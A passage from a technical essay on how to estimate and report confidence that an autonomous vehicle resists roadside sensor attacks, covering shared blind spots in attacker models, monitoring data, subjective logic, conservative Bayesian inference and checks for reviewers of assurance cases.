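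c + (1 − c) × (1 − f)^n

Suppose c is 0.832 and f, the chance that a vulnerable vehicle fails in a random encounter with interference, is 0.05%. The probability of surviving 1,000 encounters is then 0.934, because even a vulnerable vehicle would probably survive that many. An attacker who has found a reliable attack raises f to 1, and the probability of surviving even the first encounter is then 0.832.

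For airliners, earlier operation without failure makes a small f plausible. A developer facing an adaptive attacker loses this support and has only the confidence in the claim itself. The objection therefore holds for success rates estimated from random tests, but it doesn't show that confidence in the top claim is meaningless.

### A claim can expire

The top claim may also change from true to false when new equipment goes on sale or the vehicle's software is updated. A laser that only laboratories own today may be in shops in two years, and an attack that uses it would then fall within the limits of the claim. A software update can introduce a weakness, and the evidence strictly applies only to the version that the evaluators examined. New knowledge alone does not make a true claim false, because the claim sets no limit on what the attacker knows. If someone publishes a working attack next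 year using equipment that was already on sale when the claim was made, the claim was false from the start.

The claim therefore needs a date and a software version. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, after an update to a safety-related component, and when new information about threats or vulnerabilities appears.

An assessor who wants one figure for a longer period has to multiply today's confidence by the probability that the claim stays true over that period. If new equipment has a 5% chance each year of making a resistant vehicle vulnerable, a confidence of 0.832 in the claim today becomes a confidence of 0.713 that it will still be true in three years.

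### An estimator with the same blind spot

The assessor who sets b may have read the same papers and attended the same conferences as the developer's engineers. If none of them can think of an attack on several sensors, they will all believe the attacker model is nearly complete and set b too low.

Counting the omissions in older threat analyses reduces this danger, because the count doesn't depend on the assessor's imagination. People from other fields can also give their own estimates before they hear the assessor's.

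Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest a more personal check for people who decide whether to deploy highly capable AI systems. Each decision-maker writes a statement of what they understand, including a register of what they don't understand and whether it matters, and treats feelings of unease as clues to possible defeaters. For the vehicle, the register might include "I don't know how the fusion software treats two sensors that agree on a false picture", which would lead the decision-maker directly to the missing attack.

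Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios and found that it improved the analysis, but they have not yet used their proposed tests of a decision-maker's understanding. A register also omits any gap its author doesn't know about.

This objection has no complete answer, but the direction of the error is predictable because a shared blind spot leads people to underestimate b and so overestimate confidence. The assessor should treat the calculated figure as more likely too high than too low, and state this next to it.

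### Four ways to state the result

The developer still has to write something in the assurance case. The same evidence supports several statements:

| Approach | What the report would state |
|---|---|
| Restrict the claim to a named class of attacker | Confidence 0.999 that no attack in the attacker model works |
| Make completeness a sideclaim | Confidence 0.999 for those attacks, times 0.80 that the model is complete, giving 0.80 |
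| Report a range | Confidence between 0.67 and 0.95 that no roadside attack works |
| Refuse a number | The claim is unsupported, because nobody tested attacks on several sensors |

**Restricting the claim** to the attacks in the model removes the blind spot from the calculation. Of the 1,000 imagined vehicles, 600 resist all of those attacks, so the narrower claim starts with a probability of 0.6, and the four items raise it to 0.999. Rushby accepts restriction as one response to a serious defeater, and a developer would probably welcome it because it fits the work the evaluators did. However, real attackers can use other attacks, and a buyer who sees 0.999 may overlook the restriction. To recover the broad claim, the assessor has to multiply 0.999 by 0.833, the probability that a vehicle resisting the attacks in the model also resists all others, which gives 0.832 again.

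**A completeness sideclaim** keeps the broad claim and shows readers what it depends on. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this approach. Rushby writes that a developer who makes such a sideclaim is declaring that "this is where we make our stand", and he would add the past record of the analysts' method to the evidence for the sideclaim.

As with the sideclaim of independence, readers may mistake the resulting figure for the probability that the claim is true. The figure also depends on when the assessor judged the attacker model. If the network's updated confidence of 0.67 replaces 0.80, the product also falls to 0.67.

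A range shows how much depends on b. The range in the table comes from varying b between 0.50 and 0.05. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying different assumptions about dependence, and Hobbs and colleagues vary their inputs for similar reasons. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Hoang and Kaâniche (2015) provide another basis for a range. They treat any shortfall from full confidence as uncertainty, not disbelief, so a confidence of 0.67 would mean a range from 0.67 to 1.

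An upper end of 1 is hard to accept for the stopped car because researchers have already defeated other vehicles' sensors together, which is evidence against the claim. A practical drawback of the narrower range is that a developer may quote 0.95 and a critic 0.67, so the report should state which value of b leads to each end.

Hafver and colleagues prefer **refusing a number** and labelling such a claim uncertain. Many of the practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed also prefer not to give a number. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge an example that supports this view. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers were worried about seals at low temperatures, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. They also give an example against using words. Officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba interpreted the phrase "fair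 chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. For the vehicle, refusing a number prevents false precision, but the developer then can't see that a free team is worth far more than a second test suite.

The most informative report would combine the first and third approaches. It would state confidence of about 0.999 that no attack in the attacker model works, and confidence between 0.67 and 0.95 that no roadside attack works. Comparing the two shows readers what the evaluators left out. Reporting only 0.832 is the worst choice because it hides both the strong evidence about familiar attacks and the weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

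### Indefeasible confidence in a security claim

Assurance 2.0 requires indefeasible belief, which is more than a high probability. Rushby explains the idea with an example from Bertrand Russell, in which Alice looks at a clock that shows two o'clock. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she would no longer trust that reason if she learned the clock had stopped. A developer who relies on four evaluations with a shared blind spot may be in the same position. The vehicle may resist attack, but the results would have been just as favourable if it did not.

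Rushby distinguishes graduated defeat, where evidence is sound but limited in amount, from noetic defeat, where something wrong or missing undermines the whole basis of the evidence. Having too few scenarios in a test suite is a graduated defeat, which the developer can address by adding more. Omitting a class of attack from every evaluation is a noetic defeat. The ceiling reflects this difference because additional scenarios reduce r but not b.

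Rushby argues that developers can often justify a list as complete, despite critics' objection that nobody can know all the "unknown unknowns". When a system has a known set of parts, they can check every part and how the parts combine. For hazards and threats, they need evidence that the analysis was thorough. He prefers this to an argument that merely suggests its conclusion, because such an argument doesn't oblige anyone to say how large the gap is.

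The reply is convincing for the seven combinations of sensors, but much less so for the methods of disturbing them. In Rushby's practical version of the standard, assessors must be unable to imagine any new information that would change their minds. Assessors who all overlook the same method can meet that standard because they overlook it.

Rushby also suggests drawing confidence from past success, and notes that no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software assured to the strictest level of the aviation guidelines. Developers of attack-resistant perception have no comparable record. Rushby concedes that his approach requires people to be able to know and enumerate the possibilities, and that self-driving cars challenge this. He hopes to preserve the approach by gathering some of the evidence while systems are operating.

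If an attacker could make every sensor receive exactly what it would receive from an empty road, no software could tell the difference. An indefeasible argument for the stopped car must therefore show what an attacker cannot physically produce from the roadside with equipment they can buy. For example, an engineer might show that no available transmitter can cancel the stopped car's radar echo at the relevant distances. That argument would not need to list every trick, but it would hold only as long as its assumption about available equipment remained true.

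Indefeasible confidence thus seems attainable for a claim about specified kinds of interference, or for one that rests on a physical limit of this sort. The developer in the example is very far from such confidence in the top claim as written, which allows the attacker unlimited knowledge and any method that is possible with equipment that can be bought.

### When to combine the evidence

Multiplying the evidence as if it were independent is sound when the shared blind spot is small compared with the doubt that remains after the calculation. In the example that doubt is 0.002, and a b of 0.002 would double it. The 0.998 is therefore roughly right only if at most about one vulnerable vehicle in 500 has weaknesses in the blind spot alone. The developer could defend the multiplication for a claim restricted to attacks that the evaluators tried, provided the items also miss those attacks independently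 of each other. Four evaluations by different teams with their own attacker models might come closer to justifying the multiplication for the broad claim.

When the items share an attacker model, the combined figure holds only if the stated value of b is right. The developer can still use it to see that a fifth item from the same threat analysis is a waste of money, and to work out how complete the attacker model would have to be to justify a given confidence.

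The figure is misleading when a developer reports 0.998 for the top claim and leaves out b, because the doubt in the network is more than 80 times as large. It is also misleading when someone adds similar items until the total passes a required threshold, or takes b from the engineers who wrote the attacker model. An adaptive attacker benefits from each of these mistakes, because the developer has the least reason to expect an attack outside the model.

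## Deciding on the result and revising it with monitoring data

A developer whose confidence in the top claim is between 0.67 and 0.95 still has to decide whether to put the vehicle on the road. That decision depends partly on how much harm would result if the claim were false, so Bloomfield (2024), in *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, has assessors ask both how wrong they could be and how much it would matter.

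### From confidence to risk

Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two answers in a formula from nuclear safety guidance, which they call a chain of confidence:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

P(ok) is the probability that the assurance argument is correct. R(ok) is the risk if it is correct, R(not ok) is the risk without the argument, and R is the overall risk. For the stopped car, let P(ok) be the confidence in the top claim. Suppose roadside interference causes 1 unit of expected harm a year if the claim is true and 100 units if it is false. The 1 unit comes from attackers the claim excludes, such as someone with laboratory equipment.

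| Basis of the figure | Confidence | Risk in units a year |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent items | 0.998 | 1.2 |
| Upper end of the range | 0.95 | 6.0 |
| Network with a shared attacker model | 0.832 | 17.6 |
| Lower end of the range | 0.67 | 33.7 |

The risk is almost fifteen times as large at a confidence of 0.832 as at 0.998, though many readers would regard both as high confidence. Nearly all of the risk at 0.832 comes from the possibility that the claim is false.

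Suppose the operator accepts a risk of at most 5 units. The developer then needs a confidence of 0.96, but evidence built on one threat analysis can't raise it above 0.833. Clean reports from two independent teams that are free to go beyond the attacker model would raise confidence to 0.966 and lower the risk to 4.4 units. With confidence at 0.832, the developer could also lower the risk to 5 units by reducing the harm from a false claim from 100 units to about 25. Halving the vehicle's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, so a speed limit might come close to this reduction without new evidence.

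Both halves of the formula have to refer to the same event. An assessor could instead let P(ok) be the probability that the attacker model is adequate, which is 0.667 after the four favourable results. If the model is adequate, the risk is about 1.2 units. If it is inadequate, the results are uninformative and confidence is 0.5, so the risk is 50.5 units. The weighted sum is again 17.6 units. An assessor who used the full 100 units for the inadequate case would get 34, because that treats every vehicle with an incomplete attacker model as vulnerable.

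The loss of 100 units deserves as much scrutiny as the confidence, because doubling it almost doubles the risk, while doubling the 1 unit adds only 0.8. Bloomfield warns against bargaining over positions and against reducing a decision to one dimension. Both could easily happen here, since a developer who cannot raise the confidence has a reason to argue for a smaller loss.

### Which doubts may remain

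The formula needs a meaningful confidence figure. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, any probability attached to a claim is meaningless while a defeater beneath that claim is unresolved, although figures elsewhere in the argument may still be valid. In the example, the doubt about an attack on all three sensors is still unresolved, and the developer might want to accept it as a residual doubt.

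A doubt is acceptable only if the likelihood of being wrong about it, combined with the worst consequence, stays below a threshold for concern. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish four classes of doubt, shown here with examples from the vehicle.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold, so the developer must eliminate or mitigate it | Someone attacks all three sensors at once |
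| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | A reviewer judged by eye whether the vehicle braked in time in a borderline test |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold | Ten borderline tests among the 3,000 |
| Negligible | Even many such doubts together stay below the threshold | Formatting warnings in the test logs |

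Whether minor doubts are manageable depends on how many there are. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of code-analysis warnings that people have to review by hand, where 10 might be acceptable but 100 would not. Suppose each borderline test has a 0.1% chance of hiding a real failure. The chance that at least one does is 1% for ten tests and almost 10% for a hundred. That is a difference of about 9 units in the risk formula.

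The open doubt about all three sensors is significant. Each percentage point of probability that the attack works adds about 1 unit of risk. If the operator tolerates 1 unit from any single doubt, the developer has to show that the attack has at most a 1% chance of working, and published attacks on fused sensors make that claim hard to defend.

The developer should therefore treat the doubt as a defeater and test the attack, change the fusion software, limit the vehicle's use or narrow the claim. Gohar and colleagues consider a written justification especially important when someone dismisses a doubt, because reviewers can then check the reasoning. If the developer downgrades a doubt from "significant" to "minor", the record should show what they learned in between.

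### What a year without alarms is worth

The original table gives the fleet's quiet year a likelihood ratio of 4.75, as much as the penetration test. That is far too generous. Let t be the probability that a capable attacker tried during the year, and m the probability that the monitor would notice a successful attack. Assume that a capable attacker succeeds against any vulnerable vehicle. The probability of an alarm from such an attack is then t × m if the claim is false and zero if it is true. False alarms from dirt or faults are equally likely in both cases and cancel out, so

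likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − t × m)

If t is 0.1 and m is 0.5, the ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The quiet year alone raises confidence from 0.50 to 0.513.

| Probability that a capable attacker tried | Probability that the monitor would notice success | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.513 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.526 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.571 |
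| 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 4.76 | 0.826 |

The developer could justify the original 4.75 only if it were certain that a capable attacker had tried and the monitor noticed 79% of successful attacks. Even a perfect monitor would do little to justify that figure if nobody had attacked.

If all four items are independent, replacing 4.75 with 1.05 lowers the combined confidence from 0.998 to 0.991. This small drop raises the risk from 1.2 to about 1.9 units. In the network with a shared attacker model, confidence falls only from 0.832 to 0.828, because most of the doubt concerns attacks that the monitor would miss.

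Even a likelihood ratio of 1.05 may be too high, because it assumes that only successful attacks trigger the alarm. The monitor in the example responds when the sensors disagree, and it raised alarms during the penetration testers' attacks, all of which failed. If it detects failed attacks as often as successful ones, a year without alarms suggests only that nobody attacked, and the ratio is exactly 1. The ratio could even be below 1. An attack that deceives all three sensors produces no disagreement, so the monitor might detect 90% of failed attacks but only 50% of successful ones. The ratio would then be 0.91/0.95, or 0.96, and a year without alarms would slightly lower confidence.

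An alarm can therefore be more reassuring than no alarm. If investigators trace it to a capable attacker whose attack the vehicle withstood, they have some evidence of the vehicle's resistance.

Additional years without a detected attack add less confidence than they seem to. Suppose the monitor has an independent 50% chance of detecting each successful attack, and attackers try with probability 0.1 every year. Ten years without a detection then give a likelihood ratio of 1.67. But if there is a 50% chance that the monitor always detects the kind of attack that works and a 50% chance that it never does, the ratio is only 1.48 after ten years and can never exceed 2. This limit has the same cause as the ceiling on the combined evidence, since waiting longer does not reveal attacks that the monitor cannot detect.

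A developer who wants stronger evidence from the fleet should increase t and m directly. Staging attacks on vehicles in service, without warning the monitoring team, gives the developer a known number of attempts and shows how often the team notices them. Investigating every unexplained collision with a stationary object also raises m, because a successful attack could damage a car even if its sensors never disagreed.

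### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 connects road data with a safety case more formally, through safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes section 16 of the standard, which requires developers to include SPIs in the safety case.

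Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting unexpected activations of a safety mechanism. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. This matters for deliberate attacks because by the time a crash count crosses its threshold, an attacker has found an attack that works and may use it again.

The developer in the example could define four indicators:

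| Measurement | Kind | Threshold | Claim in doubt if it is crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained collisions with stationary objects | Lagging | More than none | No roadside attack hides a stopped car |
| Unexplained disagreements between sensors | Leading | More than none | Nobody has deceived a sensor |
| Staged attacks that the monitor missed | Leading | More than 1 in 20 | The monitor would notice an attack |
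| Published attacks that the attacker model omits | Leading | More than none | The attacker model covers the attacks available |

The third indicator measures whether the others can be trusted. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* proposes similar checks called "meta-SPIs". The fourth requires someone to read the research literature but needs no data from the vehicles. It is the only one of the four aimed directly at the shared blind spot.

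In a qualitative argument, an indicator can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged. A quiet year therefore leaves confidence unchanged, and the likelihood ratio of 1.05 would barely raise it. Quantitative methods can also raise confidence after good results, so they can raise it too much after a quiet year.

### Opinions with belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to update confidence while a system operates. They use subjective logic, which represents an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. If r observations support the claim and s count against it, then

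b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks and is usually 2 for a yes-or-no claim. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability of the claim before any evidence, often 0.5. The opinion's expected probability is b + a × u. This probability alone does not show how much evidence supports it. With a base rate of 0.5, it is 0.5 both before any observations and after 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable ones, while uncertainty falls from 1 to about 0.02.

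Herd and Heinemann demonstrate the method on software that detects traffic cones in a simulated construction zone. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. These counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty because they don't fully know how good the test data are.

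During the simulated drive, the monitor examines ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten frames with no violations give the indicator a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With three violations, belief is 0.58, disbelief 0.25 and uncertainty 0.17.

The update has two steps. Writing ω for the opinion on the claim and ω(SPI) for the opinion on the indicator, the rule is

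new ω = ¬ω(SPI) ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω(SPI))

Cumulative fusion (⊕) pools the new observations with the old ones. The refuting challenger operator (⊠) then moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief. Negation (¬) turns disbelief in the indicator into a challenge, so more disbelief in the indicator moves more belief in the claim. Confidence therefore rises slowly during windows without violations and falls at once when a window contains them.

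A window with violations lowers belief far more than a clean window raises it. Using the original counts, leaving out the extra uncertainty, and assuming that the share of belief moved equals the disbelief in the indicator, one clean window raises belief by only 0.0002. A window with three violations lowers it from 0.956 to about 0.716, and it would take roughly 1,150 clean windows to bring it back to 0.95. Pooling the counts instead would have lowered belief to 0.955 after the same three violations. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that their rule departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. They chose it because a violation may call for immediate action.

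In their sample run, the detector missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. By the end, the opinion was more certain than at the start but less favourable. Belief rose in a second run, which had no violations. A short night-time run left noticeable uncertainty because it provided few observations.

### Counting quiet days as successes

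The cone detector is tested whenever cones are in view, and the simulator has their exact positions. A monitor on the road doesn't have this information, and if nobody attacks the vehicle, its resistance to attack isn't tested. If the developer starts with no opinion about the top claim and counts each of 365 days without an alarm as a success, belief rises to 0.995 and the expected probability to 0.997. Bayes' rule gave 0.513 for the same year.

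The error comes from the developer counting days instead of opportunities for failure. If a capable attacker tried with probability 0.1 and the monitor would notice a successful attack with probability 0.5, the year contains on average 0.05 attempts that could have revealed a weakness. Entering 0.05 successes instead of 365 gives a belief of 0.02, an uncertainty of 0.98 and an expected probability of 0.512, which is almost the same as the result from Bayes' rule. Subjective logic can therefore represent a quiet year correctly with the right count.

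The cone example contains a small version of the same mistake. In the published procedure, a frame without cones counts as a success, so driving along a motorway with no cones would raise confidence in the vehicle's ability to detect them. Leaving such frames out of the count would solve the problem.

Dependence between observations adds to the problem. Herd and Heinemann assume that successive windows are independent, but neighbouring windows often show the same cones in the same light. They plan to relax this assumption. The companion paper, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, reserves cumulative fusion for opinions whose sources of evidence do not overlap and recommends averaging the others. Averaging would stop 365 similar days from counting as 365 pieces of evidence, but it would still count a day without an attack as a success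 for the vehicle.

The penalty for violations doesn't suit the top claim either. If investigators confirm that a roadside attacker hid a stopped car from the vehicle using equipment on general sale, the claim is false and confidence in it should fall to zero, not by a quarter. The penalty is reasonable for an unexplained alarm, which justifies a temporary reduction while somebody investigates.

Confidence should thus rise during a quiet period only as far as the expected number of detectable attempts justifies, and over a longer period it may well fall. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing uncertainty when no fresh evidence arrives, which makes sense for security because attackers' equipment improves. Suppose again that each year new equipment has a 5% chance of making a resistant vehicle vulnerable. Starting from 0.832, a quiet year with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 raises confidence to 0.839,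 but the 5% chance of becoming vulnerable then lowers it to 0.797.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects measurements to risk instead of to single claims. In their example, Denney and Pai use measurements made while an aircraft taxis by itself to revise the risk assessment behind its safety case. Herd and Heinemann consider the two approaches complementary. For the stopped car, revising the risk directly would suit the operator's decision, but the developer would still have to estimate how many attacks took place.

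### Conservative Bayesian inference

Ordinary road data have supported a more rigorous kind of statistical argument. Bayesian inference requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence.

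Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the probability of a fatal accident per mile is at most ε, the engineering goal. The developer wants to claim a weaker bound p and has driven n miles without a fatality. The lowest possible confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In this worst case, a good vehicle barely meets the goal and a bad one barely misses the bound. Such a bad vehicle is the hardest to detect because it fails as rarely as a bad vehicle can.

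Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to the claim that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. They require 95% confidence in this claim, and their engineering goal is a fatality rate a hundred times lower.

| Method | Fatality-free miles required |
|---|---|
| Classical statistics, with no prior belief | 275 million |
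| Conservative Bayesian inference, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian inference, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

Strong earlier evidence cuts the required driving to a quarter, while weak earlier evidence raises it above what the classical method requires. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a developer can spread the requirement over time. On the first day, the developer needs confidence only in the first few vehicles for the first few months. If those vehicles operate without incident, their record supports confidence in a larger fleet for a longer period.

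The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same probability of failure and that miles are independent. Zhao and colleagues accept this as an approximation for a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which studies tests that are not independent, calls a similar model of driving coarse. The approximation may be good enough for traffic and weather.

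Attackers may leave a small fleet alone and attack a large one, and once somebody publishes a working method, others can repeat it. In either case, data from the first few months are a poor predictor of the following years, so a developer cannot assume that confidence gained with a small fleet carries over to a large one.

The formula also would not raise confidence in a claim that no attack works, even if attacks arrived in a stable pattern. For such a claim, the bound p is zero. In the worst case, vulnerable vehicles fail so rarely that n uneventful encounters cannot distinguish them from resistant ones, so the formula returns θ, the confidence the assessor started with. Experience can support a claim that attacks succeed no more often than some rate above zero, but not a claim that they never succeed.

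Zhao and colleagues show that the most conservative prior for one quantity is not the most conservative for another. The prior that gives the least confidence in a bound can understate the expected failure rate, because it places bad vehicles just beyond the bound. Because the risk formula uses expected harm, an assessor who takes P(ok) from conservative inference should enter the harm that a seriously defective vehicle could cause, rather than the harm from one that barely misses the bound.

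### Events that reopen the case

Some news about a vehicle should change confidence on the day it arrives. The first column below lists four examples, and the last column gives the confidence that the network supports until someone has examined the consequences.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Confidence, previously 0.832 |
|---|---|---|
| A published attack shows that the attacker model was inadequate | All four items | 0.50 |
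| Somebody hides a stopped car from this vehicle, within the limits of the claim | The claim itself | 0 |
| The developer replaces or moves a sensor | The redundancy analysis, the tests and the alarm threshold | 0.50, unless some results demonstrably carry over |
| The developer updates the software | Every result from the old version | 0.832 times the probability that the update added no weakness |

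A published attack can lower confidence before anyone tries it on the vehicle. In the network, once the attacker model proves inadequate, the four reports no longer count as evidence and confidence returns to the prior. In the variant where an inadequate model also makes the claim less likely, confidence falls to 0.30. At a confidence of 0.50, the risk is 50.5 units, ten times what the operator accepts, so the operator would have to restrict the vehicle at once and test the attack quickly. A failed attempt to reproduce the attack would restore some confidence, but testers should also try variations of the attack.

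A sensor change can invalidate existing evidence even if it makes the vehicle more resistant to attack. For example, a lidar that recognises its own pulses may stop an injection attack, but the fusion software may then rely on that lidar more heavily. The developer therefore has to repeat the redundancy analysis and reassess the monitor's behaviour with the new sensor.

**After a software update**, the developer has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same software version. This may be impractical for a developer who updates the vehicle every month. But if each update has a 5% chance of making a resistant vehicle vulnerable and nobody retests, confidence falls from 0.832 to 0.45 within a year.

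Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new driving an update requires. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim of human-level safety. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident of this, and about 170 million at 80% confidence. The last figure is higher than 69 million because the assessor had strong evidence that the old version met its engineering goal, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. The same reasoning applies when a vehicle moves to another city.

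To recognise such events, the developer needs to know which assumptions each result depends on. Gohar and colleagues' Defeater Cards have a field for these assumptions, so that reviewers can reassess a doubt when the context changes. For the stopped car, the entry might read "assumes that no device on general sale can deceive lidar and radar together". Someone then has to check periodically which devices are on sale.

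### Reviewing a submitted judgment

Reviewers receive a claim, a confidence figure and the argument behind it. Bloomfield suggests that they end the review with a signed statement in which they give their verdict and explain why their judgment is sound. They should confirm there that they understand the system and the decision, can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim, have looked for doubts and biases, and have identified evidence that could disprove the claim.

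A reviewer can test a result in a spreadsheet by changing one input drastically and seeing whether the result responds. Graydon and Holloway exposed weaknesses in published methods this way. If the probability that the attacker model is adequate falls from 0.8 to 0.001, the network's confidence falls from 0.832 to 0.50. The calculation that gave 0.998 has no input for the attacker model's adequacy, so none of its numbers represents a missing attack.

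The table lists the main checks on a security claim of this kind.

| What the reviewer checks | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Does the claim state the attacker's limits, a date and a software version? | The limits became narrower after testers found an attack |
| Where did each group get its list of attacks? | All the lists contain the same entries or cite the same threat analysis |
| How often would each item of evidence miss a vulnerable vehicle? | The report gives only pass rates, or the same error rate for every item |
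| Has the developer dealt with every serious doubt? | A confidence figure appears beside an open doubt, or a dangerous doubt is called residual without a likelihood and a worst consequence |
| Does the method of combination fit the evidence? | Confidence keeps rising towards 1 as similar tests are added |
| Does the figure respond to important assumptions? | It hardly moves when the attacker model is assumed to be bad |
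| What did the monitoring data test? | Confidence rises every quiet month, but nobody has estimated the number of attacks |
| Does the evidence apply to the current vehicle? | The test reports are older than the latest sensor or software change |
| What result would have led the developer to reject the claim? | Nobody can name one |
| How does the figure enter the decision? | The estimated harm of a false claim fell after the operator announced a risk limit |

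Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Two groups may list the same attacks because they searched the same literature independently, and a developer may narrow a claim because customers never needed the wider one. The reviewer should ask for the history before concluding anything.

A failed check also doesn't mean the vehicle is unsafe. Bloomfield's statement allows the verdict that the case is insufficient for a judgment. That verdict is appropriate for the stopped car until somebody tests attacks on several sensors.
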